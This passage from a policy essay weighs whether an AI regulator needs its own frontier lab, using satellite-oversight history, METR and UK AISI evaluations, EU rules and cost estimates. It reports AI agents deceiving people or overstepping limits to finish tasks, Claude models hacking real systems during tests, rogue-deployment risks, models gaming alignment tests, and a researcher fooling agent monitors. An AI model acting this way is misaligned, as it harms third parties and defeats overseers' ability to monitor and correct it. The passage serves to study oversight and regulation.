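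The next application was for China's BeiDou message service. IMO first considered it in May 2018 and recognised it in November 2022, according to IHO's *Proposal on the Revised Draft Interim BDMSS SafetyLink Service Manual* (2024). At the end of 2025, IMSO had still not issued the service a letter of compliance, citing pending implementation issues. Iridium was not yet fully in use either. InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communication and Search and Rescue, 13th Session* (2026) reports that IMO was still urging the authorities for several sea areas to start sending safety broadcasts through Iridium.

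### A small body that its providers pay for

IMSO's *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of £1,445,027 and expenses of £1,288,485. These sums also covered its second job, auditing the system that tracks ships over long distances. A director general and two department heads manage the organisation for 112 member states. In January 2026, a team of three (the director general, the head of operations and one technical officer) checked that Inmarsat terminals could still send distress calls after being restricted for commercial or regulatory reasons.

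Satellite companies and ship-tracking centres pay IMSO's costs, and member states pay only to attend meetings. In 1999 Inmarsat was the only company paying, so it funded its own oversight, starting at £300,000 a year with another £100,000 set aside for enforcement. A company cannot punish IMSO by cutting its fee, because the member states approve the budget and divide it among the providers by a formula. IMSO also does not gain by admitting a new provider, because the same budget is then divided among more companies. If a dispute goes to arbitration, the company has to pay IMSO's reasonable legal fees. This matters because IMSO is much smaller than the companies it oversees, such as Iridium, which had revenue of $408.6 million in 2014.

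An AI regulator could copy the formula but would need a larger budget, because it would have to pay for computers, large-scale tests and scientists whom AI companies also want to hire. If one buyer had most of the market, a formula based on size would also make the regulator depend on that buyer for most of its income.

### Intelsat and the dispute over inherited advantages

Intelsat, the older organisation for fixed satellite links and the model for MacAskill's AGI project, was also privatised, in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this largely to the loss of support from wealthy countries. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables had forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and its rules against price discrimination meant that developing countries got the lower prices too. The end of the Cold War had also made the United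 States less interested in winning those countries over. A treaty body called ITSO remained to oversee Intelsat's public-service commitments. It still exists, and held its 42nd assembly in September 2026.

Rivals and governments worried that the privatised companies would keep the benefits of their treaty years. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Inmarsat Privatization* (1999), a law firm's note, describes an American campaign, dating from at least 1993, to remove any distortion of the market. In 1997 Thomas Bliley, chair of the House Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would have closed the American market to a privatised Inmarsat unless it met detailed conditions by set dates. The bill failed. The European Commission cleared the restructuring but indicated that it might look at it again if the company did not offer shares to the public within three years. Members also worried that Inmarsat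 might merge with ICO and dominate the satellite phone market.

There was also a dispute over whether the company should have the Inmarsat name. Some thought the name would give it an unfair advantage, while the Council insisted that the signatories had paid to build the name's reputation. In the end, the treaty body kept legal ownership, licensed the name to the company permanently and free of charge, and promised not to let anyone else use it. This gave the company nearly all the benefits of owning the name.

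The negotiators removed the obvious advantages, such as tax exemptions and immunities, but did less about the safety rules, which helped to keep Inmarsat the only provider of satellite distress services for more than twenty years after the transfer. The rules were not the only cause, since Iridium did not apply until the 2010s. When it did, Inmarsat's chief executive, Rupert Pearce, was unusually blunt in criticising the bid, according to Seatrade Maritime. Any company may oppose a competitor, but a former monopoly can draw on long experience of the rules and of the officials who apply them.

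### What IMSO can see from outside

IMSO's work is easier than an AI regulator's because it is easy to test whether a distress service works. Someone can press the emergency button and see whether a rescue centre receives the alert. IMSO can also measure how many hours a year a network is down and watch the company switch to a backup. The company wants the service to work too, so it has little reason to hide a fault from IMSO, which might help fix it.

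A model could pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, or behave differently once it was in use. Its successes would not prove it safe, because a single failure could be a disaster. The weakness at Tempe is a closer comparison, since the assessors found it before it had caused any harm. But they found it by following the path of a message through a system that engineers had designed and fully understood, and nobody can yet trace the workings of a large neural network in that way. IMSO's record therefore supports divestment for tasks such as checking security, backup plans and incident reports, but it provides little evidence about whether outsiders could find a hidden danger in a model.

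An AI regulator would also have a different aim from IMSO, which exists mainly to keep a useful service running and has a five-year notice period for that purpose. The regulator might have to stop a model within hours. If it sold its laboratory, the contract of sale would need to let it do this and give it access to the model and its training records, because it would have less influence over the buyer after the sale.

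### What an AI buyer would get

Model weights, unlike satellites, can be copied, so the regulator could sell them and still keep a frontier model for research. Its copy would need careful guarding and would be out of date within a year or two. The regulator would have to rent computers if it sold all its chips and data centres, which, like satellites, can't be copied.

Staff and secrets would be harder to divide. Under MAGIC's terms, its scientists could not work for another developer, so members would have to release them from that restriction. If members released them only to work for the buyer, nobody else could hire the people who knew how to build such models. The buyer would also want the records of past training runs, including the failed ones, which could save it years of work. If the regulator had already begun to accept licence applications, it would have to keep those applications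 out of the sale, so it would be safer to sell the laboratory before the first competitor applied.

The buyer could easily begin as the dominant licensee. Nobody else could lawfully have trained a comparable model while the exclusive right lasted, so the buyer would have the only one on the market, the only experienced team and perhaps the largest data centres. Its safety record would have been written by the regulator, which would find it awkward to refuse a licence for a model it had recently judged safe enough to run. Competitors would have to meet standards based on that model, as Iridium had to meet criteria written for geostationary satellites.

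Members could reduce this advantage before the sale by making the buyer apply for a new licence like everyone else, asking an outside body to remove design assumptions from the standards, and freeing the scientists to join any licensed developer. They could also sell the weights and training records to several companies, though this would lower the price and create more places to steal them from. If members thought the model too dangerous to copy, they could sell only the data centres, in several lots, and keep the weights under guard. Every developer would then start with less, and the public would wait longer for models as good as the consortium's.

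## Evaluators of AI today: auditing without a frontier lab

Since 2023, governments and nonprofits have tested frontier models for hidden dangers without training any of their own. Their work is the most direct evidence of how much an AI regulator could do without building frontier models, including whether outsiders can find a hidden danger in one, which IMSO's record could not show.

### Two government institutes and a nonprofit

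The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that they might escape human control. It has priority access to Britain's public AI computers, including Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is enough to test models and train small ones, but the leading companies have hundreds of thousands of chips. Ministers created the institute without a statute, so it has depended on developers agreeing to give it access to their models.

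The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, started with much less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release, but it could not force them to. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the institute its present name and told it to focus on national security and foreign AI systems, and to help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

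The last instruction required an evaluator with no frontier lab to promote an industry. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models did worse on almost all of them, and agents built on one of its models were about twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone could download the weights. For the same reason, anyone who suspects the Commerce Department of favouring American products can repeat much of the work. But evaluators cannot tell from the weights alone how a company trained a model or what went wrong during training.

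METR, a nonprofit in California, tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and reviews companies' safety claims. It has no legal powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile commentary, puts its staff at about 35. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free model access, which can be worth millions of dollars. According to Gyges, its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

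### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR used benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

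METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard for a company to shut down. Agents facing hard tasks had routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

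METR got some of its most important evidence simply by asking for it. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as crucial the architectural fact that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read this text therefore had a good chance of catching a plot. METR could not have learned this fact about four other developers' models by building a frontier model of its own.

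A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, trying to evade the software that monitors the company's agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR inferred that current models would find the monitors very hard to disable. METR was able to run this experiment because it had a skilled attacker and access inside the company.

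METR was candid about the exercise's weaknesses. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have dropped out without the public knowing. Companies could redact or anonymise what they had disclosed, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR contested few redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator could not work like this, because it has to treat licensees consistently and sometimes tell one that its safeguards are worse than a rival's.

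### A hacking test that reached real people

In August 2026 the UK institute reported that one of its tests had affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the set-up. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

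The institute found this without a frontier model of its own. It needed access to the model with its usual safeguards turned off, a realistic task, and good records of each run. But nine runs out of 43 do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask for a break-in. The results also do not explain why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic published its own analysis of that question in October, alongside an independent report.

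An organisation with more experience of building models might also have failed to cut the internet connection, judging by Anthropic's own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. One case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

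Anthropic found that fourth case because it was gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. While doing so, staff noticed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A regulator could not read that many by hand, so it would need its own large computers or the right to use the developer's, and it would have to trust an AI model to do most of the reading.

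### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

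Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the company's models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It added that if the models were misaligned after all, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the situations the company considered, though the company was less confident about the worst kind of misalignment.

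For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judged that the experiments and the training history made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". These pieces of evidence share some weaknesses, so together they support the claim less strongly than independent evidence would. For example, models that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead developers about earlier models as well as the current ones. Anthropic listed this possibility among the report's limitations, along with hidden abilities and sudden changes as models grow.

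Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

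Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would have.

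This reassurance is weak because it lasts only as long as the models remain limited. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR assessment published a month later, warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The August commentary points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of those abilities were already no longer hard enough to distinguish between its models. A regulator that licensed a model because it was not very capable would need to know when that had changed, and the tests it would rely on are getting worse at detecting such changes.

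### Experience, access or legal power?

Training frontier models has not given Anthropic a reliable test for misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues found a gap in everyone's knowledge, including that of the people who had built the models. METR (2026) had already questioned in March whether Anthropic's alignment tests for an earlier model were sensitive enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to take control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark.

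A regulator could help fill this gap with confirmatory research like that done by the nuclear regulators, such as planting known faults in a medium-sized model of its own. If a licence gave it the weights of the licensee's model, it could also plant faults in that model by further training, and would not have to rely on results from a smaller one. Neither method requires the regulator to lead the field.

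Some of METR's most useful criticisms have needed even less. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anyone with good statistical training and a copy of the survey could have made these points. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

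Access clearly made a difference to the October review, since the withheld examples changed the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring. It made more difference in November, when METR returned to automated research with far more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published this nearly four months after that date, too late to serve as an early warning.

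A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of access. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with deep access, METR's researchers were about as unsure as Anthropic's how to put it together. Building a rival model would have given METR a useful point of comparison, but only one, and from a developer with different practices.

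Legal power would have mattered most after the finding. METR can publish its view that a company may have passed a warning threshold, but it cannot make the company stop, add safeguards or answer by a certain date. A regulator with such powers could also ask for information early instead of waiting for an invitation. The 2026 reviews suggest that evaluators most lacked methods, then access and legal power, and that building frontier models would have given them little of any of these. But reviewers can miss faults they don't know how to look for, and there is no way to list the ones METR missed that an evaluator with recent building experience would have noticed.

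### Guests in a developer's offices

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic proposed to close this information gap with access alone. It asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company, but it does not ask them to build such models.

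Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

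Gyges rejects the comparison because bank examiners have the government's authority behind them, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR published its disagreement with Anthropic within three weeks of the announcement. But the objection about revocable access is sound, and METR's account of its restraint with the four companies supports it.

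The redactions are the more immediate problem. In the November assessment, METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. A public regulator would have the same problem because it would also have to keep trade secrets, but courts or a legislative committee could check its reasoning in private.

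That explanation for the redactions also bears on whether a regulator should build frontier models. Anthropic let METR see the secrets because METR does not develop competing models. A regulator with a full frontier lab would be the kind of organisation the redactions were meant to keep the secrets from. Even if it had a legal right to the information, people would probably stop volunteering things it hadn't thought to ask about, which embedded evaluators depend on.

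An evaluator can lose secrets even if it has no products to sell. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A regulator that held several licensees' weights and training methods would be a much more attractive target.

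Evaluators also need access to the right parts of a system. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that an agent is a model plus the software around it, and that better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what the product can do. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights, which an outside evaluator's access does not necessarily include.

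### Where the researchers work

Ho and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2023. One of the four kinds of institution they described was an international safety project, comparable to the physics laboratory CERN, that would give researchers large computers, engineering support and access to advanced models. Safety research benefits everyone, so individual companies may spend too little on it, and some experiments are too big for a university. They worried mainly that companies would refuse to share their leading models, to protect commercial secrets and security, and that the project would draw safety researchers away from them.

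Evaluators have had better access than they might have feared, at least at the companies that agreed to it. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unredacted drafts and further written and spoken answers. By spring 2026 it was testing four companies' best internal models, and by autumn it had desks at one of them. Because these companies all consented, this is little evidence of the access evaluators would get from an unwilling developer.

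Some researchers have left frontier companies to work for evaluators. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move from Anthropic to METR. Ho and colleagues worried about such departures because they assumed that safety researchers do the most good inside the companies. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, which limits what an insider can achieve. METR has also recruited from leading doctoral programmes, so not all of its hires come from developers. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic alone has thousands, so it cannot have taken more than a small share of the companies' staff.

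Recruits like Benton give an evaluator recent experience of how a frontier developer works, so it doesn't have to be one. But it needs a steady supply of such people, and they may be slow to think badly of former colleagues. Embedding evaluators in companies makes the choice between working for a developer and working for an evaluator less stark, because people can leave a company's payroll and still work beside its engineers. The UK institute's Alignment Project instead gives grants to researchers who stay at their own institutions. It began in 2025 with about £15 million and partners in several countries, and is the nearest thing to the joint project of 2023, though far smaller.

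### Testing by law

Developers can refuse testing under a voluntary system, so some American politicians want to make it compulsory. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would then both promote AI, through its laboratories and supercomputers, and test other people's systems.

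In 2026 the debate turned to the Frontier Act and a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have overridden much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, argued that the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. If officials must prove danger before they can act, a shortage of evidence favours the developer. Meanwhile, companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

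The main practical objection to mandatory testing is that an evaluator can enforce it only as far as its capacity allows. Congress can order an agency to test every frontier model before release, but that does not give the agency a reliable test for misalignment. An agency with a few dozen specialists would have to choose which abilities to check and how many times. If a model may go on sale unless the agency objects, a weak agency will let through models it has not tested properly, and the developer gains an official approval to show its customers. If a model must wait until the agency is satisfied, applications pile up, as they did at the Atomic Energy Commission, and politicians start demanding faster reviews.

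This objection supports giving a regulator money, staff and a right of access, but only weakly supports giving it a frontier lab. A lab would compete for the same scarce specialists and cost far more than the budget of any evaluator so far. A small agency could still do some things well from the start, such as checking a company's security, reading its incident reports and requiring it to keep the records that better tests will need.

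A test before release would also miss the period when a company uses a model only internally. METR therefore prefers to assess whole companies at regular intervals, as it did in early 2026, rather than individual models at release. Regular assessments suit a licence better than a one-off examination because they can cover changes to monitoring, staff and internal use after the regulator has approved the first training run.

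### The European Commission as regulator and funder

The European Commission already has many of the legal powers that METR and the two institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

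The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the company's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before training.

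The AI Office, which does this work, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them worked on the safety of frontier models. That year it sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission therefore has the reverse of METR's problem, since it has the right to inspect but must buy or recruit much of the expertise to understand what it finds.

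The Commission trains no frontier models, but it pays others to develop models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres, began work in 2025 on open models for European languages. Its budget is about €37 million, more than half of it from an EU programme, which is too little for a frontier training run. The planned "AI gigafactories", very large data centres meant partly for training advanced models, could matter more. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in 2025. If a European company used one to build a leading model, the Commission would have to judge a model trained on computers it had helped pay for.

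The two tasks are only partly separate. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it put research and innovation in different units from regulation and safety, but under one director and in a department that also promotes Europe's digital industry. A separate body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, owns the public supercomputers, and the Commission shares control of it with member states and others. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

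This protects against some conflicts better than others. The Commission neither develops frontier architectures nor sells models, so it has little reason to copy an American developer's secrets or prefer a particular design. Its duty to promote European AI is the more likely source of bias. An official might be more lenient with a developer whose success would justify the gigafactories, or stricter with that developer's foreign competitors, and separating two units would not remove a goal that their superiors share. To reduce the risk, the Commission could have outside experts evaluate the model whenever it had funded the developer or its computers, and publish as much of their report as secrecy allowed. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so nobody yet knows how it would treat a model it had helped fund.

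## One licence application under each option

In this hypothetical case, a consortium has lost its exclusive right and now licenses four developers of frontier models. One of them applies to train a model with an architecture the consortium never used. The consortium's models wrote out their reasoning in words, as the best models of early 2026 did, and its main safety tests depend on reading that text. The applicant's model reasons in long strings of numbers that nobody can read, so the applicant says the existing tests do not fit.

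The applicant offers a substitute called a decoder, a second program that translates the numbers into sentences. To show that it works, the applicant trained fifty small models, planted a hidden aim in half of them and used the decoder to look for it. The decoder found the aim in 23 of the 25 models and raised one false alarm. The planned model would take a thousand times as much computation to train as each small one. The regulator has to decide whether the decoder would still work on a model of that size, and whether it could find an aim that nobody had planted.

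### With a full frontier lab

The regulator's engineers have recently trained large models, so they can tell whether the applicant's training plan is realistic. But they have never trained this kind of model, and at first they would understand the decoder no better than other good engineers. Their computers are the bigger advantage, because they could use them to repeat the experiment on small models and then at a tenth of the planned size, which would be much better evidence about the full model.

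To do that, they would have to build the applicant's architecture, which would give the lab a working copy of a competitor's design. An applicant that foresaw this would hand over what was listed in the licence rules and argue about the rest. It would be especially slow to volunteer its failed experiments because they would save a rival the most time, though the regulator would also learn the most from them about how the system goes wrong.

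If the lab sells its models, a refusal protects its sales, and a long delay protects them nearly as well. Reviewers could cause that delay without acting in bad faith, by making one reasonable request after another for more experiments. An appeal to the regulator's own board would go to the people responsible for the lab's budget. An independent tribunal would be fairer, but most of the experts who could advise it would work for the regulator, the applicant or the other three licensees, which would also gain from delay.

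### With a safety research lab

Scientists at a safety research lab would be good at finding gaps in the applicant's evidence, but less good at predicting how the full training run would go. They could train their own small models and plant aims in them that the applicant had never seen. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a public AI developer run by several mid-sized countries, projects that a leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026. If cost rises in proportion to computation, each small model would cost about $1.1 million, all fifty about $55 million, and a run at a tenth of full size about $110 million.

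The regulator could make the applicant pay for the medium-sized run by granting a first licence that covered only that run. The regulator's staff would choose the hidden aims, watch the training and operate the decoder, and the design would never leave the applicant's building, so the applicant could be more open. But the applicant would have spent $110 million by the time it asked for the second licence, and the regulator would find it harder to refuse. The Atomic Energy Commission took the same risk with the Detroit breeder reactor.

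This regulator has no sales to protect, but its scientists might still judge a decoder too harshly, because they invented the text-reading tests and a working decoder would make much of their work obsolete. An appeal tribunal could check their judgement fairly cheaply by paying an outside team about $11 million to repeat ten of the small models. It would then not have to choose between two groups of experts on trust.

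### After divestment

Suppose instead that the regulator sold its lab, and the buyer is now one of the other three licensees. The regulator can read the application, inspect the applicant's security and hire people to repeat the experiment. Many of the people qualified to repeat it work for the applicant's rivals or recently left them. The applicant would probably trust the regulator's own officials with its secrets, but would want to know exactly which consultants would see them.

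A refusal gains the regulator no business but protects it from blame, so the regulator could refuse whatever it did not understand. It could instead take the applicant's word for the decoder because it had no grounds to object. The most detailed objections would probably come from the three other licensees, all of whom want the application to fail. A tribunal could easily be impartial, but it would depend on hired experts as much as the regulator did.

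Whatever happens to the lab, the applicant will appeal against a refusal, but hardly anyone except a competitor has a reason to appeal against an approval. The rules should therefore also let a member state, or a scientist on the regulator's staff who disagreed with the decision, appeal against an approval.

### When the applicant uses the regulator's old design

Suppose the applicant proposes a larger version of the consortium's own former architecture. A regulator with a full frontier lab would understand it better than anyone except the applicant, could use its existing tests, and could repeat the main experiments within days. But its scientists may have overlooked some way for such a model to hide its plans. If so, they have also overlooked it in their own models, and a finding against the applicant would be a reason to shut those models down too.

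Disclosure would be riskier for the applicant than in the original case, because the lab's engineers could add an improvement to their own design almost at once, while they might need months to make use of an unfamiliar architecture. The lab's attachment to its own design and its competition with the applicant would bias its judgement in opposite directions, but these biases might not cancel out.

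A safety research lab would have no competing product, but it would trust tests it had spent years refining on this architecture. After divestment, the regulator would still use standards written around that architecture, and the company that bought the lab would know those standards best.

Under all three options, the regulator could put its old tests through the same experiment as the decoder, with 25 hidden aims planted in models that write out their reasoning. If reading that reasoning revealed only 20 of the aims, the regulator would have little basis for rejecting a decoder that found 23 because it missed two. An outside team should plant the aims, because the regulator's scientists might choose ones their tests were good at finding.

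### What it costs to stay at the frontier

The $1.1 billion estimate covers hardware and electricity for one training run, but not staff. Abecassis and colleagues expect that figure to reach $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computer cluster to rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolated from past growth and urge caution about the results. Anthropic's chief executive, whom they cite, had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

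A lab also runs many experiments for each model it finishes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If that share still holds, a frontier lab needs roughly $11 billion of research computing in 2026 and $66 billion in 2028. This arithmetic is crude, but it gives about $5 billion for 2025, which is near the $4.1 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training that year.

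Companies spend much more in total because they also run models for customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic has also made $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also said in the filing that computing costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under multi-year deals. A regulator that had to ask governments for a new budget every year would often have to pay the higher price.

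The largest AI data centre in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site of about 2,263 megawatts for 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A regulator could rent part of a data centre, since a single training run does not necessarily fill a whole site.

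Staff would cost much less than computers but might cause more political trouble. Anthropic's staff cost it over $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). At that rate, 500 people would cost $600 million a year. Much of the industry's pay is in shares, which averaged $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). An international body has no shares to offer, and ministers would have to defend paying its researchers many times what they earn themselves.

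Abecassis and colleagues think their multinational developer could compete with the companies without matching their spending if it pooled computers and bet on new approaches that need less scale. That may be good advice for countries that want their own model, but it suits a regulator less well, because a regulator needs experience with its licensees' methods.

A lab that stayed behind the frontier would cost far less to run. Denain and Wu report that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in roughly the year to mid-2025. Costs have risen since then, but a safety research lab that trained small and medium-sized models would need a budget closer to those companies' budgets than to OpenAI's.

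### How quickly the knowledge ages

A regulator that closed its lab could keep its last frontier model, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, would soon match it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first equalled the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the overall leader, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo. If the regulator's last model had been level with the best public ones, people could expect to download an equally good model within about three to six months. The lag could be longer if the regulator's model had been as good as those that companies keep to themselves.

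Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. A developer narrows that gap with its next release, but a regulator that has stopped training falls another day behind every day. Its computers would also fall behind quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a regulator that owned the largest one at conversion would have about an eighth of the leader's capacity after 21 months.

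Raschka measured test scores, not what people know. Somebody who has watched a large training run go wrong will probably recognise the signs years later. Knowledge of what current models can do and how developers train them loses its value much sooner. A new architecture can suddenly make some of it useless, even for a regulator that still runs a lab.

The knowledge that goes out of date fastest is also hard to buy in written form. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the competition for Chinese AI researchers, describes a training "recipe", including the choice of data, the tricks and the record of what failed, that only a few dozen people at each company have. A recruiter it quotes thinks only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. When one of them changes jobs, they take much of the recipe with them.

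A regulator could hire a few such people each year on fixed terms. Even at several million dollars each, they would cost a tiny fraction of the $11 billion a frontier lab needs. They would still be bound by confidentiality agreements with their former employers, and they might prefer the methods they knew. The regulator would therefore want people from more than one company, and would keep them away from their old employers' applications.

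### Which AI does the auditing?

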